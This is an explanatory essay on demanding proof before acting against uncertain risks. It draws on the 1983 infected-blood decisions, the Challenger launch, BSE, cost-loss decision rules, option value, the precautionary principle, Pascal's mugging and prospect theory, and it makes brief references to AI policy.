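# Demanding certainty before acting on uncertain future risks

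## What does it mean to demand certainty before acting?

To demand certainty before acting on a risk is to refuse precautions against a possible harm until someone proves that the harm is real. People make this demand in medicine, engineering, environmental law and, more recently, in arguments over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It is sometimes reasonable, because precautions cost money and sometimes cause deaths, and nobody can act on every suspicion. It becomes a problem when nobody can obtain the proof before the harm occurs, or at all.

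In 1983, British health officials had to decide whether to wait for certainty about a risk to people with haemophilia, an inherited disorder in which blood does not clot properly. Many patients relied on Factor VIII, a clotting protein that manufacturers concentrated from the pooled plasma of large numbers of donors, many of them American. AIDS had appeared in the United States, its cause was unknown, and a few people with haemophilia had fallen ill. In early May, officials drafted an answer for the Prime Minister to give if asked, saying there was as yet "no conclusive proof" that American blood products had transmitted AIDS. But in the background note they sent with it, they wrote that the evidence pointed to blood as a likely route, as the Infected Blood Inquiry established in *The Report* (2024).

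On 9 May Spence Galbraith, who directed the national centre for tracking infectious disease, recommended in a letter that all products made from American blood donated after 1978 be withdrawn until the risk was clearer. Diana Walford, a senior doctor in the health department, thought this "premature" and "unbalanced", because it ignored the danger of removing a major source of treatment. The letter never reached ministers, and the imports continued. On 1 September Kenneth Clarke, then minister of state for health, said of the suggestion that blood might carry AIDS, "There is no conclusive proof that this is so." His department had meanwhile been preparing a leaflet for blood donors in which the answer to the same question was "Almost certainly yes".

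The Infected Blood Inquiry reported that around 1,250 people with bleeding disorders in the UK contracted HIV, and that three quarters of them have died. Withdrawing American concentrate in May 1983 could not have saved them all, because the first suspected British AIDS case, a patient in Cardiff, had last received it in 1980. Clarke has since defended the phrase as a perfectly accurate account of medical opinion at the time, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Blood inquiry*. Norman Fowler, then secretary of state, called it "regrettable" but doubted that better wording would have made a crucial difference, according to BBC News' *Blood inquiry*.

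The Infected Blood Inquiry rightly agreed with Clarke that the sentence was "technically correct", but still judged it "indefensible" because it gave false reassurance about a danger that officials privately thought likely. The department also treated the decision as all or nothing. Even without conclusive proof, doctors could have postponed elective surgery, kept concentrate for emergencies, or temporarily gone back to cryoprecipitate, an older treatment made from far fewer donors.

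### Two ways of being wrong

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that expresses how likely something is, given the available evidence. The expected loss from a harm is its probability multiplied by its size. If a product has a 5% chance of killing 1,000 people, the expected loss is 50 deaths. A precaution that would prevent this harm entirely but cause 10 deaths is well worth taking, even though the harm will probably never happen. The precaution becomes worthwhile once the probability of the harm exceeds 1%, its action threshold, which is far short of proof.

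Anyone who decides whether to act on an uncertain risk will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm is acting against a risk that turns out not to be real, and a missed warning is failing to act on a warning about a risk that turns out to be real. Scientists usually call these errors false positives and false negatives.

These errors rarely cost the same. During the London cholera outbreak of 1854 the physician John Snow recommended disabling a water pump in Broad Street, because nearly all of the 83 local people who had died in the first days had drunk from it. If Snow was wrong, as the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* explains, the price was some angry and inconvenienced residents. If he was right and the pump stayed in use, more people would die. The authorities took the handle off the next day. (The outbreak was already waning by then, so the handle probably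 deserves less credit than legend gives it.)

Austin Bradford Hill, the British statistician who helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, argued in *The Environment and Disease* (1965) that the strength of evidence needed before acting in medicine should depend on how much harm the action would do if the suspicion were mistaken. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, since a mistake would do no great harm. He would replace a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace on fair evidence. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or burn a fuel at home that they dislike.

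Famous cases are a poor guide to how often early suspicions come true. All 14 case studies in the European Environment Agency's collection concern missed warnings. Its editors also invited industry representatives to submit false alarms, but no suitable example emerged. This may be because false alarms are rare, or equally because they are hard to document, since after a precaution is taken no one can observe what would have happened without it.

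### Who must prove it, and how strongly

The burden of proof determines which side must supply the evidence. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be before anyone acts. In a criminal court, the prosecutor carries the burden, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. A legislature can set the two separately, though people often confuse them. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that a 1973 Swedish chemicals law required manufacturers to show beyond reasonable doubt that a substance was safe, but let regulators take precautions on a scientific suspicion of risk.

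The burden of proof can also shift without anyone noticing. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest temperature at which their seals had flown. The seals were rubber O-rings that stiffened in the cold, and the forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees. NASA managers objected strongly. In an ordinary review, the contractor has to show that the rocket is ready to fly. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he and his colleagues found themselves trying to show that night that it was not: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Lund dropped his objection, and all seven crew members died after the launch the next morning.

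The engineers who opposed launching Challenger in the cold knew their data were thin. Hot gas had leaked past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F as well as on colder ones, though it had done much less damage in the warmth. The evidence couldn't prove that the launch was safe or that it was unsafe, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose the argument.

### Four forms of the demand

People who demand certainty before acting don't say what evidence would be enough or when they need it by. This distinguishes the demand from an ordinary request for better evidence, which is often reasonable. The demand takes four forms.

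In its plainest form, demanding certainty means demanding proof beyond doubt. No science can meet that demand, because later findings can always modify earlier ones. Hill did not think this gave anyone "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have", or to put off the action it called for. In October 1983 the trade union leader Clive Jenkins asked the British health department what it would count as conclusive evidence on AIDS and blood, given that nobody had yet identified the agent. According to the Infected Blood Inquiry, the department repeated its position and acknowledged that the circumstantial evidence was strong, but did not say what further evidence would be enough. If officials had answered that two more cases in patients with no other exposure would change the policy, and that they would review the question in December, they would have been making an ordinary request for more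 evidence.

A danger can also be real when it can't be proved beyond doubt. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Challenger commission, pointed out to one of the engineers that five of the joints had not failed. A "proof" the night before that the cold would make them all fail would therefore have been wrong. The engineers knew that the cold raised the risk. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager who was in the room, explained in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* that he still regards the task they faced as impossible.

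Other people will accept less than certainty but insist on an observed case of the harm. In the 1970s, when the makers of leaded petrol challenged the US government's power to restrict it, Judge Wilkey wrote in dissent that "the best (and only convincing) proof of potential harm" was harm that had already occurred (quoted in Environmental Law Reporter, 2011). Judge Wright, writing for the majority, replied in effect that agencies "unequipped with crystal balls" still have to evaluate changes whose effects nobody can foresee with certainty.

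Wilkey's rule works tolerably for harms that are small, frequent and quick to appear, because the first few injuries supply the evidence, though only after people have been hurt. It works badly when the harm takes decades to appear, and worse when the first clear case is the catastrophe. Engineers found gas leaking past an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. According to The Public's Radio, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that flights continued because the fault had not yet caused a disaster. It would have been sensible to ask for evidence that could be gathered before a disaster, such as cold tests of the rubber by a fixed date, and to allow no cold launches in the meantime. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for delay, had been trying to get data on the rubber's resilience since the previous October.

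Boisjoly also faced the demand that a risk have a precise probability before it counts. When managers asked him to quantify his concern, he told them he could not, and could say only that the conditions were moving "away from goodness". Leaving a risk out of the calculation because it has no number amounts to entering it as zero, which is itself a precise number and usually the least defensible one.

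A rough range is often enough to make a decision. For the product discussed earlier, the precaution is worth taking if the probability of harm is above 1%. If every serious estimate lies between 2% and 30%, a more precise figure would not change the decision. If the estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, it could, so a better estimate is worth asking for. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. It held that the workplace safety agency had to show a "significant" risk before tightening its limit, and it faulted the agency for pursuing a policy of no risk at all. But the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket", according to the case summary on Justia, a legal website, and the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty.

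The fourth demand is for expert unanimity, which Snow could not have met. The Royal College of Physicians had considered his theory that dirty water spread cholera and rejected it as "untenable", and most of the relevant scientists blamed the air. Robert Koch announced that he had found the responsible bacterium only in 1884, thirty years after the pump handle was removed. Requiring unanimity lets a single dissenter block action, whatever that person's reasons. Still, plenty of minority opinions are wrong, so an official ought to ask how many experts share a view and why the others reject it. The answers should raise or lower the estimated probability of harm, but they need not settle the decision on their own.

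### When does finding nothing count as evidence?

All four demands are more persuasive because people easily mistake "no evidence of harm", which describes only what a search has found, for "evidence of no harm", which is a claim about the world. Hill complained that researchers far too often read "no significant difference" as "no difference". Statistical convention makes this worse, because researchers usually report an effect only if chance would produce one that large less than 1 time in 20. This rule guards against false alarms, but it means a small study can easily miss a real harm. Hill also listed nine features that make a cause more believable, such as a strong association or a rise in illness with dose. People have used the list to dismiss possible causes that lack a feature, although *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* stresses that he never intended it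 for that purpose.

After vets first identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, the British government kept citing an absence of evidence "when no evidence was actually being sought", according to the European Environment Agency. The government's early position depended partly on the belief that cows did not pass the disease to their calves. Research to check this began only in 1989, and it eventually showed that they did. Nobody ever surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle were entering the food chain.

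Finding no evidence of harm should reassure us only to the extent that real harm would have shown by now. Suppose regulators think each of 1,000 new substances has a 20% chance of being harmful, so about 200 of them are, and suppose a harmless substance never looks harmful.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 substances are harmful, and each harmful one had only a 10% chance of showing its harm by now. About 20 would have shown harm, leaving 180 harmful substances among the 980 that still look clean. Finding no harm so far therefore lowers the chance that a given substance is harmful only from 20% to about 18%.

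If a real harm had a 90% chance of showing by now, then 180 of the 200 harmful cases have been detected, and 20 remain among the 820 cases with no sign of harm. The chance of harm has dropped to about 2%, so finding nothing is now good evidence of safety. In general, if the prior probability of harm is *p* and a real harm would have shown by now with probability *d*, the probability of harm after finding nothing is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). When *d* is zero, as it nearly is if nobody looks, the probability stays at *p*.

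A long delay between exposure and illness lowers *d*. Cholera strikes within hours or days, so two weeks without cases at a suspect pump would be good evidence that the pump was safe. Asbestos takes decades to cause illness, so healthy young workers were very little evidence of safety when the physician Montague Murray gave evidence of an asbestos death to a British committee in 1906. Galbraith applied the same reasoning to AIDS. He wrote that very few Factor VIII users had developed the disease, but that this did not make the risk small, because the disease took so long to appear. By June 1983 the department itself estimated that delay at several months to as much as four years.

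People can still disagree about what goes into the arithmetic. In July 1983 Clarke wanted a fellow minister to stress, if asked, that the risk to people with haemophilia was "very small". Galbraith had looked at much the same handful of cases and concluded the opposite. Calling a probability low is a judgement, and anyone who relies on it should explain where the number came from and how thoroughly anyone has looked for evidence.

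Waiting for proof is also a decision. While the British department waited, patients went on injecting the concentrate. Walford was right that withdrawing it carried risks, but so did leaving it in use, and only withdrawal was held to a demand for proof. In AI policy, the choice between acting early on poor measures and waiting for proof that may come too late is called the evidence dilemma. Jeffrey E. Harris, writing about environmental regulation, observes that a label, a fee or a limit on use may be enough early on, and that officials can partly undo such steps if they prove mistaken. The longer an agency waits, the more money firms invest in the existing technology, and the harsher any later remedy may have to be. Harris also argues that an agency can restrict a product while studying it.

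## When is waiting for more evidence a mistake?

Waiting for better evidence is a mistake when the damage done in the meantime will probably outweigh the benefit of the evidence. To compare the two, people first need to know how likely a harm must be to justify a precaution. Weather forecasters have had a rule for this since at least 1922, when the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström wrote about the effectiveness of weather warnings.

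### The cost-loss rule

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* sets out the rule for someone who can pay a cost C to protect against a possible loss L from bad weather. For example, a council may have to decide whether to grit its roads on a cold evening. If it does nothing, it loses L whenever ice forms, so its expected loss is *p*L, where *p* is the probability of ice. If it grits the roads, it pays C whether or not ice forms. Gritting is cheaper on average when C is less than *p*L, or when *p* is greater than C/L.

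Grit doesn't prevent every accident, though, and most precautions are similarly imperfect. Suppose a precaution removes only a share *e* of the loss. Acting then costs C plus the expected loss that remains, *p*(1 − *e*)L, while doing nothing still costs *p*L. Acting is cheaper when C is less than *pe*L, so the action threshold is

*p* > C/(*e*L).

If a precaution costs £1 million and would halve a loss of £200 million, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 1/(0.5 × 200), or 1%. The same calculation works for lives, as long as the precaution and the loss are measured in the same units. Someone who insists on 95% certainty before taking this precaution is behaving as if it cost £95 million.

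Real thresholds are often low. The few published estimates that Richardson found put the ratio of cost to loss at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel to load on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A council that follows the rule will therefore have many false alarms. When the chance of ice is 12.5%, it will grit unnecessarily seven times out of eight. Eight nights of gritting cost the same as one unprotected night of ice, so the council breaks even at that probability and saves money at any higher one.

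The rule minimises average losses over many decisions, so it suits a council facing a whole winter of cold nights better than a small business that one bad loss would bankrupt. Richardson shows that risk-averse people should act at lower probabilities than C/L, because they are willing to pay extra to avoid the big loss. That result assumes that the cost of protection is certain. When the precaution is also risky, risk aversion does not automatically favour it. Withdrawing Factor VIII in 1983, for example, carried its own risk of deaths from bleeding.

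The other difficulty is estimating *p*. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance, and correct their figures if it doesn't. Nobody has such a record for a new chemical, though a rough range for *p* is often enough when the threshold for acting is low.

### What can waiting gain?

The cost-loss rule compares acting now with never acting, but it is usually also possible to act later. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) gives the example of someone organising an event for Saturday. Cancelling on Friday costs more than cancelling on Thursday, but the forecast will be better by then. The paper shows that the organiser needs to know how much the forecast is likely to change overnight, as well as the current chance of bad weather. In tests on real temperature forecasts, a decision rule that used this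 information did better overall than three simpler rules, although for some combinations of costs one of the simpler rules beat it.

The same reasoning applies to slower risks. Suppose a harm is real with probability 10%, would cause a loss of 100, and is completely preventable at a cost of 4. The action threshold is 4%, so acting is better than ignoring the risk for good. But suppose also that research will settle the question within a year. Acting now costs 4. If a government waits, there is a 90% chance that the harm turns out not to be real and it pays nothing. There is a 10% chance that the harm is real, in which case it pays 4 and also suffers whatever share of the loss has become unavoidable in the meantime. If that share is *d*, the expected cost of waiting is

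0.1 × (4 + 100*d*).

Acting at once costs 4, and waiting costs less than that on average whenever *d*, the share of the loss that the delay makes unavoidable, is below 0.36. If *d* is 5%, waiting costs 0.9 on average. If *d* is half, waiting costs 5.4 and is a mistake. So it can be sensible to wait even when a risk is well above its action threshold, and people who want more evidence are not necessarily being careless.

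The calculation favors waiting too much, because research rarely finishes on schedule with a clear answer. Suppose next year's study has only a one in four chance of settling the matter and otherwise reveals nothing, so the government pays the 4 anyway. Waiting is then better only if *d* is below 0.09. If there is no chance of learning anything, waiting is never better. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) makes the same point more generally, that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting.

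Anyone who proposes to wait should therefore be able to name the study they are waiting for and say roughly when its results are due. The British government could not have done so for much of the BSE crisis, when it cited a lack of evidence that nobody was trying to collect. The estimate of *d* also has to include the time needed to put a precaution in place once the evidence arrives. If a safer product takes three years to develop, the damage will continue for three years after the proof comes in. Such lead times matter a great deal for advanced AI, whose arrival date is also unknown.

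### Harms and precautions that nobody can undo

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the value of waiting into environmental economics with *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached similar conclusions in the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when development is irreversible and nobody yet knows how much the land is worth in its natural state. Planners who leave it alone can decide again later, when they know more.

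OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of planners deciding whether to preserve a forest or clear it for farming. If they leave it standing for now and later preserve it, they get a benefit of 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. If they leave it standing for now and later clear it, they get 140 in either case. Planners who wait can therefore get 320 by preserving the forest if it proves valuable, or 140 by clearing it if it doesn't. If they commit today to preserving it for ever, they get only 60 if it contains nothing valuable, and if they clear it today, they can never get the 320.

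The value of waiting in such a model is the expected value of choosing after the facts are in, minus the expected value of the best choice beforehand. It can't be negative, since planners who learn nothing useful can still do what they would have done without the research. In the earlier example, planners pay either 4 now or an average of 0.4 after the research, so the value of waiting is 3.6. The average damage from the delay, 10*d*, must then be subtracted from this.

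In Arrow and Fisher's model, waiting means leaving the forest alone, so waiting is the precaution. But people who argue for waiting in a dispute over a suspect product usually mean that everyone should keep using it. If the harm can't be undone, restricting the product during the research keeps future options open.

Precautions can be irreversible too. A power station that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that irreversible damage favours acting sooner and irreversible spending favours acting later. If a pollutant stays in the air for a century, the main risk is acting too late, because tightening the rules after learning that it is more harmful than expected will take decades to have much effect. If the pollutant clears quickly but the equipment lasts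 for decades, the main risk is that companies will be stuck with machines they didn't need.

Suppose that in the 10% example the government could recover half the cost of its precaution if the harm proved not to be real. Acting now would then cost 2.2 on average instead of 4, and waiting would be better only if *d* were below 0.18, half the previous figure. This is a good reason to start with measures that officials can partly reverse, such as the labels and fees that Harris recommends.

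Economists had not clearly established by 2006 which kind of irreversibility is more important for climate change. Several of the models that Pindyck reviewed implied that governments should start slowly, because they could not recover the money they spent but could always cut emissions a bit more later. Models that included a possible catastrophe supported faster cuts, but only if extra pollution made the catastrophe considerably more likely. If a disaster would happen regardless, *e* is zero and no precaution is worth paying for. Pindyck also noted that the modellers had mostly assumed these catastrophes instead of inferring them from evidence.

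The prospect of better science is an equally weak argument for delay and for haste. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a product whose harm builds up with use, as with carbon dioxide or asbestos. A government that expects to learn more can save money by waiting to act until it has, but it will carry a larger risk in the meantime and may have to cut back drastically later. In this model, the prospect of learning justifies earlier prevention only when people's "prudence", which measures how strongly they respond to a riskier future by saving more, is more than twice their aversion to risk. Gollier and colleagues consider this condition restrictive but plausible.

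Some of the argument over irreversibility is about what the word means. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs in only one direction. Pindyck more usefully asks whether a choice made now would stop people from doing something they might plausibly want to do later. Even when it would, irreversibility may have only a modest effect on the decision. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, the value of keeping options open justified more conservation, but it mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

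### Who should decide how much proof is enough?

If the action threshold depends on costs and losses, somebody has to decide how bad the losses are. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid making such moral judgements as part of their work. He reasoned that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses, but no amount of evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is a moral question.

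Rudner argued that a factory inspector should demand very high confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but needs much less to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked them the question that way. He quoted a textbook that said there was "nothing sacred" about the usual 5% level in statistics.

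Hill later applied the same principle to morning-sickness drugs and cigarettes. But another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, thought that Rudner had misdescribed the scientist's job. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Jeffrey imagined testing a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The evidence might justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children. A scientist can't tell from the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active virus" which use people have in mind, and a general scientific law will have many uses, so there is no single correct standard of proof for accepting it. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it.

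Richardson examined yes-or-no forecasts of rain made five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. They were of some use only to people whose ratio of cost to loss was between about 0.2 and 0.6. Forecasts that gave a probability were more valuable to all users and helped a much wider range of them, because each person could apply their own threshold for acting. Patients with haemophilia in 1983 also had different thresholds. Someone due for elective surgery could postpone it with little harm, while someone with a severe bleed needed Factor VIII that day. Even a rough official estimate of the chance that Factor VIII carried AIDS would have been useful to both of them, whereas the statement that there was "no conclusive proof" didn't help either.

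Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 80%, and must have decided that the evidence for that was strong enough. He was right that some judgement always remains, since someone has to decide when to stop checking the figure. But that judgement matters much less, because changing an estimate from 80% to 75% seldom alters what anybody should do, whereas changing "proved" to "not proved" often does.

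Advisers can't always report a probability. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by arguing that they have to communicate their results in particular forms. An adviser who has to mark a product "safe" or "unsafe" must choose a threshold, and the honest course is to state it.

### The precautionary principle

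Governments have turned some of these ideas into law under the name of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm before it is proved. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* collects versions that vary a good deal. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as an excuse to put off cost-effective precautions when the environment faces grave or permanent harm. This rules out one bad argument for delay but doesn't specify which measures to take. The European Union's food law of 2002 allows provisional measures, pending better information, when scientists have identified a possible harm but are still uncertain about it. In the UN climate convention, by contrast, governments agreed that they *should* take precautionary measures, so doing nothing requires an explanation.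 Sweden's chemicals law of 1973 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to sell the product.

The European Environment Agency's definition of the precautionary principle calls for "an appropriate strength of scientific evidence", which may vary by case, and for weighing the pros and cons of both action and inaction. This is close to the cost-loss rule combined with Rudner's point about the standard of proof. The agency also accepts that too much precaution can deprive society of useful innovations and lines of research.

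A much stricter version, which statisticians call the minimax rule, is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. It needs no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody knows them, but it can lead to absurd choices. Suppose a precaution costs 99 and would halve a loss of 200. The worst case is a total loss of 199 with the precaution (99 plus the remaining 100) and 200 without it. Following the minimax rule therefore means taking the precaution even if the chance of harm is one in a million, while under the cost-loss rule the chance would have to exceed 99%. Jeffrey called minimax "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". As he explains, the statistician Abraham Wald had shown that following it usually amounts to assuming the least favourable probabilities.

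Sunstein, a legal scholar, made the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every option carries risks, so a rule against taking any serious risk forbids everything, including the precaution. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator that keeps a drug off the market until its safety is certain may let patients die whom the drug would have saved. He thought people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. Walford's complaint about Galbraith's letter in 1983 was similar.

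The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting the worst-case rule to situations that meet three conditions, which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about any gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the alternatives must have outcomes that they can't accept. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can invoke the rule by making up a disaster. These conditions protect the rule from Sunstein's objection, but they make it apply less often. A complete withdrawal of Factor VIII would not have met them, because patients could have died of bleeding as well as of AIDS. Postponing elective surgery comes much closer to meeting them.

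In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel applies the precautionary principle to precautions as well. If slight evidence of serious harm is enough to close a nuclear plant, then slight evidence of serious harm from the coal that would replace it must count too. If a version of the principle would forbid its own remedy, it can't guide the decision, and we need a version that can consistently recommend something. Among the remedies that can be consistently recommended, Steel would choose the less costly.

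Sunstein's objection defeats any rule that forbids whatever might be dangerous. It is much weaker against rules that require officials to compare the risks of acting with the risks of not acting, and both Gardiner and Steel defend rules of that sort. The remaining dispute is over how much extra weight to give the worst outcome when the probabilities are very unclear.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

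The cost-loss rule is awkward too, because its action threshold shrinks towards zero as the possible loss grows. A precaution that costs 1 and would halve a loss of 2 trillion is worth taking if the chance of harm is more than one in a trillion.

Jeffrey noticed the same pattern in some old arguments. He suggested that Socrates was defending the search for knowledge by arguing that knowledge would be so valuable that even a small chance of finding it justified the effort. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort, a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it is enough. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal similarly argued that people should wager on God's existence because the possible reward was infinite.

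Nick Bostrom presented the pattern as a puzzle in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a name Eliezer Yudkowsky had given the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back much more tomorrow. Pascal thinks this very unlikely, so the mugger raises the offer. Eventually he claims to have magical powers and promises an astronomical number of extra days of happy life. However small a probability Pascal assigns the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to outweigh it, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

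Most people think Pascal made a mistake, but it is hard to say exactly what. Perhaps the probability that a promise will be kept should fall as the promise grows. A man who claims he can give you a million years of life is less believable than one who offers ten pounds, and if his credibility falls faster than the reward rises, bigger promises make the offer worse. This is sensible, but nobody has shown that the probability must always fall fast enough.

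A more practical reply is that *e*, the share of the harm that the precaution removes, could be zero or negative when a risk is so speculative that nobody can tell whether the precaution would reduce it or increase it. The size of the loss then no longer matters. Pascal, for example, has no reason to think that giving up his wallet makes a vast reward more likely than keeping it does, because for all he knows some other being might reward people who refuse to give in to muggers. Asteroid strikes are also very unlikely in any given year, but astronomers can count the objects, and finding one early clearly helps.

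The bluntest solution is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of one in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men don't worry about. More recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton has defended a cut-off of around one in two quadrillion. Experiments can test whether people actually treat small chances as zero, but there are strong objections to adopting this as a rule.

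Whether a risk falls below a cut-off depends on how people divide it up. Suppose a country uses 1,000 chemicals, each with an independent one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. By Buffon's standard, regulators should ignore every one of them, even though the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 1%, far above the cut-off. Regulators could add up the risks first, but they would need a way to decide which risks belong together, and the cut-off doesn't provide one. The cut-off also makes a tiny difference in probability decisive. Regulators would count a catastrophe just above it in full but spend nothing to prevent one just below it, even if it would kill everyone.

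Giving up the cut-off also creates a problem. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine a long series of trades, each of which slightly reduces the chance of winning a prize but makes the prize enormously bigger. Each trade looks good, but someone who accepts them all exchanges a near-certain benefit for an almost hopeless chance of a huge one. To avoid this, a person has to either refuse some trade, turning down an enormous gain to avoid a very slight increase in risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. All three options are unpleasant, and philosophers have not agreed on which to accept.

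Officials rarely need to solve this paradox, but they need to be suspicious of very small risk estimates. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when a safety argument produces a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion. If one in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious error, and the risk is one in 10,000 when it does, the overall risk is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure.

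The puzzle about Pascal's wallet also has little to do with risks of a few per cent. People reasonably insure their homes against fires that are much less likely than that in any given year. Someone who dismisses a 2% chance of catastrophe as too speculative may have good reasons to think the real figure is far lower, or that the proposed precaution wouldn't work. They should give those reasons, because 2% is not a minute probability.

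## How do people treat certainties and small probabilities?

Under the cost-loss rule, every percentage point of probability is worth the same, so cutting a risk from 5% to zero is worth as much as cutting it from 55% to 50%. Most people depart from this rule, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how. Their results explain some refusals to act on uncertain risks, but several predict that people will take too many precautions.

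### Sure gains and sure losses

The best-known experiments come from *Prospect Theory* (1979), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They gave students and university staff hypothetical choices in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family earned about 3,000 a month. People first chose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. They then chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, which divided both original probabilities by four. Kahneman and Tversky asked both questions about winning money and again about losing it.

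| Option | Chose it when winning | Chose it when losing |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 80% | 8% |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% | 92% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% | 58% |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% | 42% |

Expected utility, the standard economic theory, lets people value money however they like, as long as they multiply each value by its probability. Under this theory, someone who prefers the sure 3,000 must also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000, because dividing both probabilities by four doesn't change which option is better. But most people switched. Kahneman and Tversky explained this switch, called the common-ratio effect, by the certainty effect, in which an outcome's certainty leads people to give it more weight than its probability warrants.

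Kahneman and Tversky found the same thing with a version of a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. They found that 82% of people chose a certain 2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34% chance of 2,400 against a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% chose the gamble on 2,500. The extra 1% chance of getting nothing mattered much more to people when they could avoid it completely than when they would probably get nothing anyway.

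Certainty makes an option less attractive when the outcomes are losses. Given a choice between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% of people took the gamble, although its average loss was larger, at 3,200. Paying for a precaution can feel much like accepting the certain loss, since the cost is certain and the harm is only probable. People prefer the gamble partly because they give an 80% chance less than 80% of the weight of a certainty, and partly because losing 4,000 doesn't feel a third worse than losing 3,000.

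Those gambles involved no delay, and delay seems to make the sure cost look even worse. *A Tale of Two Tails* (Epper and Fehr-Duda, 2018) cites several experiments in which people tolerated more risk when the outcome was further off. Someone asked to pay now to prevent a probable loss in ten years therefore has two reasons to gamble, since the payment is certain and the loss is far off.

But this result depends on the loss being fairly likely. Kahneman and Tversky also offered a choice between losing 5 for certain and a one in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, which is the same loss on average. This time 83% preferred to pay the 5. So their experiments give no reason to expect people to refuse cheap precautions against unlikely disasters.

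### The probability weighting curve

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, tried to measure how much weight people give to each probability. They had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts. The median student treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $8 for certain, more than the average loss of $5, but treated a 95% chance as equivalent to losing only $84.

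The formula they fitted to such answers gives a probability *p* the weight

w(p) = p^g / [p^g + (1 − p)^g]^(1/g),

where g was 0.69 for losses. If g were 1, the weight would simply equal the probability. For a 5% chance, 0.05 to the power 0.69 is 0.127 and 0.95 to the power 0.69 is 0.965. These add up to 1.092, which becomes 1.136 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.127 by 1.136 gives about 0.11, so a 5% chance of a loss has the weight that an 11% chance ought to have.

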